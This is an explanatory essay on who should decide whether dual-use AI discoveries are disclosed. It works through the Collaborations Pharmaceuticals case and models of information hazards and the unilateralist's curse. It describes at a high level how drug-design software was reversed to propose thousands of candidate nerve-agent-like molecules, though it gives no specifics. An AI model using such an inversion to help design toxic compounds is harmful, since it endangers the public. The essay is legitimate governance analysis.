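# Who should decide whether a dual-use AI discovery is disclosed

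## What exactly is decided when a dual-use discovery is disclosed?

A dual-use discovery is a result, method, model or capability that can serve both a beneficial and a seriously harmful purpose. Biologists, chemists and computer-security researchers have made such discoveries for decades, and research that uses artificial intelligence (AI) now also produces them. For example, software that steers chemists away from toxic drug candidates has to contain some information about what makes a compound toxic. The holder of a discovery is the person or organisation that has it and can disclose it, such as a university group, a government laboratory or a small company. Disclosure means telling anyone outside the holder about all or part of the discovery, privately or publicly. One small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in 2022 published a warning about its own work and refused to give the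 White House its data.

Some of the disagreement about who should decide whether to disclose a dual-use discovery comes from treating disclosure as a single choice. Publishing or withholding a discovery involves several smaller decisions, and a body that is well placed to make one may be badly placed to make another.

The term "dual-use" has two senses. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the term at least as far back as a 1993 article on weapons of mass destruction, and in arms control it still means civilian technology that also has military uses. In the other sense, it means technology that can do both good and harm, whoever uses it. The two senses differ because an army can put biology to beneficial use by vaccinating its soldiers, and a civilian can do harm by cloning a voice to commit fraud. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use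 of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to AI in both senses. The second sense is the one that matters for disclosure, and the harm has to be serious, since almost any knowledge can be misused. The life sciences use a similar threshold. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, cite the established category of "dual-use research of concern", which covers work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety on a broad scale.

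### Four kinds of discovery

AI research yields at least four kinds of dual-use discovery, and they differ in how much work a misuser would still have to do.

- A **result** is an output that someone can read and act on, such as a list of molecular designs or of flaws in a piece of software.
- A **method** is a way of getting such outputs. It lets a reader produce results that the discoverers never looked at.
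- A **trained model** is a program whose internal numbers, its weights, a developer has already fixed by running it over large amounts of data. Anyone with a copy can skip that expensive step.
- The **finding that a model has a dangerous capability** is knowledge about a tool. Testers learn that a model, perhaps one already on sale, can do something that would help a person cause serious harm.

Pannu and colleagues want developers to test biological models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, while there is still time to add safeguards. But the tester may be an outsider, whose reasons for disclosing a capability finding or keeping quiet differ from those of the model's owner.

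These forms of knowledge also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which people are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Publication helps these people most. A deep scientific insight helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams, because a strong team could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who lack the money to train a model. Publishing the paper but withholding the software therefore hinders only those potential misusers who could not reproduce the software themselves.

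### One disclosure, several decisions

The philosopher Thomas Douglas starts from what ethicists call the dual-use dilemma. A scientist must choose whether to produce or share something that has good and bad uses, and it is unclear what she ought to do because she cannot remove the risk of the bad uses without making the good ones less likely. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas points out that scientists usually have more than two options. They might publish part of the work, for example, or restrict who can read it. He also includes choices made by people other than scientists, because a policymaker considering whether to censor journals faces the same kind of trade-off.

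Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, sort the options by content (what the holder releases), timing and distribution (who receives it). An invented case with trivial stakes shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that a university group trains a program on photographs of hedge mazes, hoping to help wardens find lost visitors. The program turns out to work out the shortest route through almost any maze from a few pictures taken at the gate. Wardens could reach a frightened child in a minute. Contestants in the annual maze race, which carries a cash prize, could cheat. The group might settle on this:

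| Part of the discovery | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that such a program exists | Race organisers and maze owners | At once |
| The routes through particular mazes | The owner of each maze, for that maze only | At once |
| The method | Other researchers, in a published paper | After the race season |
| The software | Wardens who agree to conditions of use | Once the organisers have new rules |

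The organisers need the warning to ban cameras from the course, but they don't need to understand the method. The wardens need working software, and the paper wouldn't help them. A group that kept the method back for longer, or put everything online tonight, would still be answering each of these questions, if only by default.

Ovadya and Whittlestone list several options for timing: release on a fixed date, a fresh assessment at regular intervals (every two months, say), release when some outside event occurs, such as another group publishing the same technique, and staged release of increasingly powerful versions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, orders the choices in four levels: full publication, publication with the sensitive parts removed, access for vetted outsiders only, and delayed release, in which the holder announces now that the material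 exists and why it is restricted.

Researchers already split their disclosures in this way. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how vulnerable AI search engines are to manipulation through public posts, includes the measurements but omits the templates for generating manipulative content. The research team said it might release more material after a review, in a form that nobody could use directly.

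### What telling and keeping quiet each put at risk

Each part of a discovery can carry its own information hazard, a risk from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term and distinguishes several forms. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could work out in detail unaided. Sometimes the most useful part is the demonstration that something, such as a nuclear bomb, is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already published, because there are countless ways to do harm and a warning about one of them shortens an adversary's search. For example, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018).

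Revealing that a discovery exists is itself a disclosure with consequences. Navaie's level of delayed release rests on the assumption that a holder can safely announce the discovery and the reason for withholding it. If the idea itself is dangerous, the announcement may reveal most of what matters. Concealment can also give information away. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

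Someone who keeps a discovery secret can usually disclose it later, but someone who publishes it cannot recall the copies. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" to describe how, once people have access to a technology, nobody can generally take it away. Access still spreads gradually, because malicious actors have to learn of a capability, turn it into something usable, and find it worth the trouble. Face2Face, a technique for altering a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, but nobody had built it into an easy-to-use product. Its creators had chosen not to share their code.

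A holder who stays silent can disclose later, but a disclosure cannot be taken back. This is a fairly good reason for an unsure holder to wait. It is weaker than it looks, because a leak or an independent rediscovery can end the secrecy at a time the holder did not choose, and harm that an earlier warning would have prevented cannot be undone.

Secrecy can also stop people from finding out how large the danger is. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, a poison made by certain bacteria, which existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The journal agreed to let them publish without depositing the genetic sequence in a public database, as they had asked, because no treatment existed yet. Lewis and colleagues observe that withholding the sequence also limited the number of groups able to develop one. When other laboratories later received strains of the organism,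 they found that an existing antitoxin did work, contrary to the original report. This is only one case, and critics of the decision have the benefit of hindsight. Had the first report been right, misuse would have been more dangerous and a treatment more urgent, which would have strengthened the arguments for both secrecy and sharing. But sharing early with a few vetted laboratories would have exposed the error sooner, at much less risk than general publication. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend whatever form of disclosure most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

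### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Which form that is depends on the people who would receive the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from one another, and whether they could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether anyone would work on a defence, whether an effective defence is possible, and how much it would cost to put it in place everywhere.

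Whether disclosure favours attack or defence often depends on how feasible a defence is. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing it would almost entirely favour attack. In a less one-sided case from 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door of a building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. By his own account, there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings across the world.

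The other large factor is whether attackers would find the knowledge anyway, and Douglas's arithmetic can show how much hangs on it. He imagines an influenza project with a 50 per cent chance of producing a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000. Its expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is

0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500 lives.

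Not starting has an expected value of zero, so by this calculation the scientist should not start. The value is zero because Douglas stipulates that nobody else will ever make the discovery. Suppose instead that attackers have a 3 per cent chance of finding the method unaided and using it, and that the total risk if she goes ahead is still 5 per cent. Doing nothing is then worth −0.03 × 100,000 = −3,000, and going ahead is the better choice. At 2 per cent, doing nothing would be better again, and few people who hold a real discovery could tell a 2 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one.

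The argument that "they would find it anyway" is legitimate but very easy to abuse. Shevlane and Dafoe put two limits on it. First, a holder should consider the whole population of possible attackers, because a state agency may be able to reproduce a model that most criminals could not. Second, a holder should disregard the likelihood that another research group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. The second limit is disputable. A holder who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week adds very little safety by staying silent until then, but if every group reasons this way, none will hold back. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* uses the argument in its permitted form. It argues for publishing partly because firms already sell manipulation of AI search, so attackers can buy the know-how while defenders lack the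 measurements, and it offers evidence that such a market exists.

Much of the debate about AI has borrowed its answers from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor first and the public later, a practice called responsible or coordinated disclosure. This suits software because programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, automatic updates carry it to users, and somebody else would probably have found the flaw soon anyway. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to write fake news and fake reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also borrowed from software security. Two master's students at Brown University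 rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

On this view, neither side had asked whether the comparison held. When criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, the "flaw" they exploited was that people recognise each other by voice, and no vendor can patch that. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They reason from examples, not measurements, and leave out the other benefits of openness,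 such as faster science and outside scrutiny of laboratories. Their conclusion also fits some AI discoveries badly. A list of software flaws found by an AI system is still knowledge about software, so the old custom may suit it well.

### Deciding, vetoing, advising and knowing

Once the decision is divided into parts, different bodies can have different roles in it. A companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), lists who should be involved, and by what process, as questions separate from what to release. One body may decide what happens. Another may have a veto, which lets it block a proposal but not substitute its own. Another may be consulted beforehand, though the decider can reject its advice. Another may only be told the outcome, with no say in it. In the maze case, the university group could decide, each owner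 could veto publication of the route through his own maze, the race organisers could advise, and the contestants could be told the new rules.

A veto can block publication, as a government censor's does, or block an attempt to withhold a discovery. Navaie's proposal creates the second kind by requiring a committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert to approve any restriction. An incomplete case for withholding is a reason for the committee to refuse.

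The candidates for these roles are the researcher, her employer, the funder, the journal, the government, the scientific community through its societies and boards, and the public whom misuse would affect. Several of them already take part. The World Health Organization's *Governance of dual-use research*, the report of a September 2025 meeting, covers how journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher assess risky papers. Whether a body has the legitimacy to hold its role, and not just the power, is a separate question.

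The researcher or firm that makes a discovery usually decides first, because nobody else yet knows about it. Even they may not recognise its dual-use potential; according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many life scientists may not fully realise when their work has it. If they do, they cannot seek advice from a journal or submit to a government's veto without revealing something, which is itself a disclosure. At a minimum, then, they alone decide whom to tell first.

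## What did one small drug-discovery company decide?

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was not accountable to anyone when it made its discovery. The company, in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs to treat rare and neglected diseases. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, founded it in 2015. According to WRAL TechWire, a local business news site, it has just over a dozen employees and has received close to $17 million in federal funding since 2016.

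Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Ekins and Fabio Urbina, the scientist who operated the software. Both had an interest in appearing careful. But Ekins has since criticized himself fairly harshly, which makes his account of his omissions easier to believe.

### The experiment

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The organisers invited the company to give a talk on how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* dates the invitation to 2020, whereas Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), a radio programme with interviews of both men, dates it to 2021. The conference took place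 in 2021, so either date is possible. Even if the earlier date is right, Ekins does not seem to have used the extra time for reflection. He told Radiolab that they were running out of time when the idea came to him, and that he had not given it much thought.

The company's software normally avoids toxic molecules. Ekins proposed reversing that aim, and Urbina ran the program overnight. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, none of which anybody synthesised. The candidates included VX, a nerve agent and one of the most toxic chemical weapons ever made, and several other known agents. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than VX.

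Neither man had thought about misuse before the invitation, although the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. Years later Ekins described the experiment to a workshop of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) records him as saying that he had no training in dual-use questions, had not assessed the benefits and risks, and had no plan for limiting the danger. He said that because he owned the company, he was the oversight.

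Two people therefore decided to create the list, and all the later decisions depended on that one. Once the list existed, somebody could steal it, leak it or ask for it.

Ekins and Urbina then decided to stop. According to Scientific American, they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program at all, and they agreed not to narrow down the results or test anything. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University who had no part in the work, thought this was exactly right. He said that once they could show the threat was possible, they had an obligation to push it no further. But without tests, nobody could say how dangerous the molecules really were, and critics later based their case on that uncertainty.

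### Delete the list, keep it, or tell someone

Urbina now had a file of possible chemical weapons on his computer. Both men told Radiolab that they had considered deleting it and carrying on as if nothing had happened. They held back because they thought other people could produce a similar file, or already had, since comparable tools were widely available. In the commentary they later published, they added that they could erase the molecules but not their knowledge of how to recreate them.

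This is a good argument for warning people but a poor one for keeping the list. Ekins and Urbina could have deleted the file and still given the warning, because the warning depended on the software having produced such a list, not on any particular molecule in it. One reason to keep it, according to Radiolab, is that the list might help in an emergency if somebody else recreated it and began making the compounds. But it would help only if the investigators knew whom to ask and Ekins agreed to share it. Meanwhile the company had to guard the file, which Urbina encrypted and kept on a computer with no internet connection.

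Giving the warning was also a risk. "We could inspire instead of prevent," Urbina said. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom describes. As a compromise, the two men decided to tell the conference that the problem was serious but show nobody the specifics.

The audience were scientists and disarmament experts, who met online that year. Ekins told WRAL TechWire that there was almost complete silence, followed by a lot of discussion. These were sensible people to tell first, since many of them worked on the treaties that such molecules would violate. But Spiez had assembled them, so Ekins and Urbina never had to work out who most needed the warning.

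### From the talk to the article

More people took part in the decision to publish. Ekins and Urbina wrote their commentary with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, who worked at Spiez Laboratory. Ekins notes in his slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that Spiez "reviewed and approved" the text before submission.

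That approval may not deserve much weight. Spiez had the expertise, but it had also asked for the talk, hosted it, and employed Invernizzi, one of the four authors. *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up letter in the same journal, gives his address as Spiez Laboratory, within the Swiss defence department. The original commentary stated that he had contributed in a personal capacity and that its views were not necessarily those of the laboratory or the Swiss government. That statement stops readers from taking the article for Swiss policy, but it doesn't make the reviewers independent of Invernizzi, who was their colleague.

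Spiez's approval was closer to a well-informed colleague's advice than to an outside check. A Swiss institute had no obvious power to stop an American company from publishing, so the approval probably mattered only because the authors chose to ask for it. To reject the article, Spiez would also have had to conclude that its own invitation had led to something too dangerous to print. Ekins does not say who at Spiez read the draft, whether Invernizzi had any part in the review, or what would have happened if the laboratory had objected. None of this shows that the laboratory judged badly, and an institute that exists to protect people from chemical weapons had good reason to be strict.

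The journals were further removed from the project. According to *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post on Ekins's website, the authors first tried *Science*, then answered several rounds of comments from reviewers and editors before the article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They had already withheld the details of their approach from readers, though the reviewers could see them. Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then "censored" the text, cutting details the authors had left in.

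The result was a form of tiered access, in which recipients get different amounts of a discovery according to need and trustworthiness. The public got the finding and a vague outline, the reviewers got the method, and nobody outside the company got the list. For the first time, people with no stake in the talk could overrule Ekins, and they used that power to remove detail. It is less clear whether they removed enough. A few months later, Ekins told Radiolab that it was "bad enough" to have put out an article that told people how to do it. He may have been speaking loosely, but he had helped choose what to leave out.

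The article took five months to publish and, by Ekins's account, came out by accident before anyone had told the authors. If he is right, nobody chose when the finding became public. The National Academies also recorded the release as unintentional and noted that anyone could read the article for free for a month. Both accounts come from Ekins, and the journal's editors may remember it differently.

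Withdrawing the article would probably not have helped, since nobody could have recalled the copies. An earlier private warning was more realistic. The authors had five months to alert a government other than Switzerland's, but the first American contact on Ekins's list is with the White House in March 2022, after the article was published.

### The White House asks for the data

White House staff asked for a briefing that month. Ekins, Urbina and some of their colleagues joined a video call with officials from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy. Ekins had the impression that the officials saw his team as slightly crazy people who might release everything. The officials asked whether the information was somewhere secure, and then whether they could have it.

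Ekins had been waiting for that question, and he said no. As he remembers it, the officials said they would have to accept his answer.

He told Radiolab that handing over the list did not feel right. He also said that giving out the molecules would be "like a red flag to a bull" because chemists would work out which were the easiest to make and then make them, and he did not want to be responsible. Other scientists had asked for the same data, and he refused them as well.

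The second reason fits the scientists much better than the White House, since nobody had proposed that the government should publish the list. The programme's presenter, Latif Nasser, raises a different worry about the government itself. He says officials might use the list to anticipate an attack or to write regulations, but a powerful state also employs chemists who could make the molecules. Ekins does not say in the interview that he distrusted the American government. Radiolab also mentions that in the same month the United States destroyed its last stockpile of VX, as the treaty against chemical weapons required.

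He could argue more convincingly that every extra copy of a secret is another chance for it to leak, and that refusing everyone is easier than making exceptions for those who seem trustworthy, because each exception encourages others to ask for one. That would justify treating the White House like any other applicant, at least until it could explain why it needed the list.

But Ekins had justified the warning by saying that anyone could do this. If so, government chemists could have made their own list, and his refusal kept very little from them. Withholding the list would then matter only so far as a finished list saves somebody work. It would save the most for a chemist who could make a compound but could not have run the software, which is roughly the person Ekins described. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Goldilocks zone. A federal laboratory with both skills falls outside it. It therefore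 made sense to refuse the scientists who wrote to him, but refusing the government probably did little to hinder defenders or protect the public.

The officials had made a request, not a legal demand, so the episode does not show how far a firm could resist an order. Even if refusing was prudent, that does not settle whether the decision was legitimately Ekins's to make.

He remained in contact with the government, and officials could evidently use his knowledge without the list. WRAL TechWire reports that he also met the Central Intelligence Agency, the Department of Defense and the State Department. His slides also mention a phone call from the FBI, a talk to the Australia Group (a forum of states that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons) and a 2023 trip to Brazil sponsored by the State Department.

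According to the National Academies' record, he also heard from people who wanted to use the technology for malicious purposes, including designing chemical weapons, and he turned them away. Urbina's fear was partly right, because the publicity did reach people with bad intentions, but it is unknown whether it helped any of them.

### How dangerous was the list?

Some specialists came close to saying that the molecules posed no real danger. If that was true, Ekins had little to protect or warn about.

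Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the article "a little bit too alarmist". In her view, it described a thought experiment, and an idea for a molecule is a long way from an actual weapon. Scientists have often tried to make known agents slightly more harmful and have very often failed. She compared the list to the ingredients for very elaborate cakes, which a reader would still need the skill and the kitchen to make. She also told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory was not possible in practice. She said regulation would be premature until someone showed that the software could readily help to produce weapons.

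Chris von Csefalvay, a critic from inside the field, agrees in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that researchers can use drug-design software to cause harm, but says practically everyone in computational chemistry already knew this. He calls the likelihood that a molecule designed this way will ever pose more than a theoretical threat "very, very low". He argues that the software cannot reliably predict whether anyone could make a compound at reasonable cost, and that weapon designers care about much besides toxicity. He adds that a state that wants a nerve agent already has effective ones to choose from, and that existing antidotes should work against new agents of the same type. He fears that alarming headlines will lead to rules that hinder honest researchers and that determined adversaries will ignore.

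He had a point about the headlines. The original commentary described only predicted toxicity, but accounts of it tended to drop that qualification. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), the notes to a podcast with two of the commentary's authors, described thousands of new weapons at least as toxic as VX. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* criticizes the "doomsday headlines" in several newspapers and magazines, and also doubts that AI will yield apocalyptic poisons in the near term.

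Other scientists were more worried. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so easily could still help people make weapons faster. At the 2025 workshop, Lynda Stuart, who had co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, said that designs on a computer are only hypotheses until someone makes them. She was speaking mainly of biology, and added that tools for designing molecules are unusually powerful because the task is comparatively simple and data are plentiful. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center said that a design tool can be useful without being completely accurate.

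In the original commentary, the authors had already conceded part of the critics' case. They said that they had neither made the molecules nor checked whether anyone could, and that doing serious harm still took some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology. But they expected the remaining steps to become easier. In their follow-up papers they neither withdrew the warning nor tried to prove that the molecules would work. The title of the July 2022 letter calls the affair a "teachable moment", and a 2023 paper was about prevention. Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues (2023) extended the warning to protein-design software in *There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?*

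This reply does not answer the critics' main objection, because nobody has shown that any new molecule on the list would work as a weapon. But the authors could have shown this only by making and testing the compounds, and Wolpe praised them for not doing so. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's condition for regulation is therefore hard for any responsible company to meet. A government laboratory might meet it under strict safeguards, but it would have to create new chemical weapons to learn whether software can design them.

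*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of research on cancer drugs, separates two claims that were often confused in the dispute. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program and how many candidates the search then yields, but it did not show that those candidates are toxic. On this account, the hazard comes from the ease of redirection and the number of candidates, and does not depend on the claim that they are toxic. That seems right, but the size of the hazard also depends on how hard the later steps are, which the critics know more about than the software's makers. Keeping the list secret was reasonable because honest researchers lost almost nothing by it, though the list was probably much less dangerous than the press suggested.

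### What the authors recommended, and what Ekins came to doubt

The original commentary had proposed some precautions. The company would restrict access to its future models, the field might set up a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities, and universities should teach ethics to computing students as well as to chemists. The 2023 paper expanded these into ten recommendations, which Ekins lists in his slides.

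Four of them deal with knowledge and advice:

- learn from the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a code of conduct for chemists
- consult AI ethics institutes or other experts
- give computing students more training in ethics
- train scientists in companies to recognise dual-use potential

Three of the proposed measures would limit access to the tools. Developers could make users join a waiting list, offer a model only through an interface that answers requests without giving anyone a copy, and train models on encrypted data. The other measures are to keep a human involved in the process, mention dual-use potential in publications, and regulate software and its applications.

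None of the ten recommendations specifies who should make the decision that Ekins faced on the White House call. The advice to consult experts comes closest, but it leaves the company free to ignore them. The recommendation to mention dual-use potential in publications would lead many more authors to take the risk that Urbina worried about.

Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use*, which opens with this case, argues that good intentions and better training are not enough, and that governing such threats requires attention to the social contexts of science. The case supports that view, because training might well have made Ekins pause before the experiment, but he would still have been his own overseer. He seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since he later suggested to WRAL TechWire that the industry set up ethical oversight committees for AI. In his slides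 he calls for oversight of computational research that others could use to design toxic agents, though whether governments should provide it is a separate question. He also wants researchers to weigh benefits against risks before they start, and to plan how they will share or withhold the results. Like von Csefalvay, he worries about overreaction, and asks whether opponents of science would use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

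Ekins has also come to doubt the decision to publish. In the slides, he notes that publication led to more engagement with dual-use problems, but asks, "should it have even happened?" According to the National Academies' record, he admitted that he would likely not have published the work had he foreseen the consequences.

Regret from the man who gave the warning is striking, but it is weak evidence that the warning did more harm than good. He is not on record as saying which consequences he meant. Some of the harm affected him personally, including the approaches from would-be weapon makers, but he may never hear from anyone who benefited, such as a chemist who restricted access to a model after reading the article. Lentzos said in 2022 that the work could be a useful springboard for policy. His regret is better evidence about how the company made its decisions. He had not foreseen the consequences,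 and nobody else had the job of asking him about them before the experiment.

In the table, "nobody named" means that Ekins and Urbina mention no one. The last column lists people who had an evident stake or useful knowledge, but whom they do not mention consulting.

| Decision | Who decided | Consulted | Not consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the software's aim | Ekins and Urbina | Nobody | Experts on ethics or on chemical weapons |
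| Stop without making or testing anything | Ekins and Urbina | Nobody named | Experts on chemical weapons |
| Keep the list instead of deleting it | Ekins and Urbina | Nobody named | Any government |
| Describe the result at the conference, without specifics | Ekins and Urbina, at Spiez's invitation | Nobody named | Other firms with similar software |
| Submit a commentary to a journal | The four authors | Spiez Laboratory, which approved it | The US government |
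| Cut further details | The journal's editor and reviewers | The authors | Any government |
| Release the article when it appeared | Nobody, if Ekins is right that it was an accident | Nobody | The authors |
| Refuse the White House the data | Ekins | Nobody named | An independent adviser |
| Refuse other scientists the data | Ekins | Nobody named | An independent adviser |

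## Why can a well-meaning firm go wrong by deciding alone?

A firm that wants only to do good can still disclose something it should have kept secret, because it overestimates the benefits. The risk grows when several parties have the same discovery and any of them can disclose it alone, since only one of them has to make this mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

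"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of the group think it too risky to publish, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. This can happen even if he is neither greedy nor vain, because any member can reveal the discovery alone, so the outcome depends on whoever has the most favourable opinion of publication.

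### Five labs and one harmful disclosure

The argument uses a simple model in which several actors can each take some step, and the step happens if any one of them takes it. The step has a true value for the common good, which is the same whoever acts, but nobody knows that value. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is independent of the other actors' errors and as likely to be negative as positive. Each actor takes the step if its own estimate is above zero.

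Suppose that a disclosure is truly worth −1, so that nobody should make it, and that each lab's error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A lab wrongly discloses if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If N labs each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them discloses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

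This is 58 per cent for five labs and 97 per cent for twenty. It rises because the most optimistic estimate tends to lie further above the truth when there are more labs, even if no lab is more careless. Once one lab publishes, the others' restraint achieves little. OpenAI, for example, was still withholding the full GPT-2 when two students published their own version.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The highest bidder wins, but has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Bidders want a gain for themselves, whereas every actor in Bostrom and colleagues' model wants what is best for everyone. Good motives don't remove the curse, because they don't make a lab's estimate accurate. Training might help a lab notice harms it had overlooked, but some error will remain, and the more labs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make a large error.

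A majority vote of the five labs would approve the harmful disclosure only 3 per cent of the time, because three labs would have to make the same mistake.

Requiring all five to agree can block a disclosure that should go ahead. Suppose the disclosure is truly worth +1, perhaps because it would warn hospitals to prepare. One overly pessimistic estimate is now enough to stop it, and a unanimity rule blocks it 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse with the sign reversed. In their example, the underworld would have released the Norse god Baldr if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

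Giving every interested body a veto therefore replaces the error of disclosing too much with the error of disclosing too little. If disclosures worth −1 and +1 came up equally often, a perfect judge would make only the good ones and gain an average of 0.5 per case. A majority vote of five would gain 0.47, and the only lab with the discovery would gain 0.34. Letting any one of five disclose would gain 0.21, as would requiring all five to agree.

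All these figures assume that the labs err independently. Real labs read the same papers and use similar software, so they often make the same mistakes. The table shows how shared errors change the chance that a disclosure worth −1 goes ahead. In the middle column, half the variance in each lab's error comes from a source they all share.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Identical errors |
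|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, the only holder | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Any one of twenty | 97% | 65% | 16% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% | 16% |

Shared errors make the labs behave more like a single lab, which weakens both the curse and the cure. A unanimity rule also blocks the good disclosure less often as errors become more alike, falling from 41 per cent of the time when errors are half-shared to 16 per cent when they are identical. If all five labs make the same mistake, it no longer matters which of them decides, and only somebody with different information can correct it. A committee of five drug-design companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than its size suggests, and a toxicologist or a disarmament expert might add more to it than a sixth company would.

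### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a moral rule they call the principle of conformity. Under it, someone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by just enough that the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely. The rule also applies to someone who could block an action alone.

The most obvious remedy is for the holders of a discovery to talk to each other. If the five labs averaged their independent estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to about 0.45, and the harmful disclosure would go ahead only 1 per cent of the time. But a holder may not know who else has the discovery, and asking around may reveal it. People who have heard the same facts can also still disagree.

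A lab that cannot consult anyone can require a higher estimate before it discloses, just as a prudent bidder offers less than she thinks the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds, assuming that true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two labs, each should disclose only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above about 1. In the example, four labs that act on any positive estimate make the harmful disclosure about half the time. With the higher threshold they make it 9 per cent of the time, and they still make a disclosure worth +1 in 94 per cent of cases. That is a good trade-off, but each lab has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally cautious.

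The remaining way is to defer to others about what to do while keeping one's own opinion: "comply in action, defy in thought", as Bostrom and colleagues put it. Almost any rule that picks a single decider would help. They show that even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, although they don't recommend it, since the tallest person may have poor judgement and nobody would accept the rule. They offer three more plausible ones:

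- Follow existing laws and customs where these discourage acting alone.
- Hold a majority vote among those able to act, and abide by it.
- Where no vote is possible, imagine one, and act only if you think it would pass.

Deferring to national law can recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a disclosure will permit it. A vote would exclude any lab that never developed the capability because it thought the work too dangerous, which tilts the result towards enthusiasts. It would also exclude the people whom misuse would harm. They could hardly judge the disclosure without learning what it contains, and telling them would disclose the discovery before they voted.

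Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, suggest that the holders could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. A small firm could carry out only this version of the vote on its own, and it depends on the same judgement that was in doubt. A firm that likes its own plan will probably imagine that others would like it too. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the exercise still helps somewhat, provided the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

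### Would more conformity do harm?

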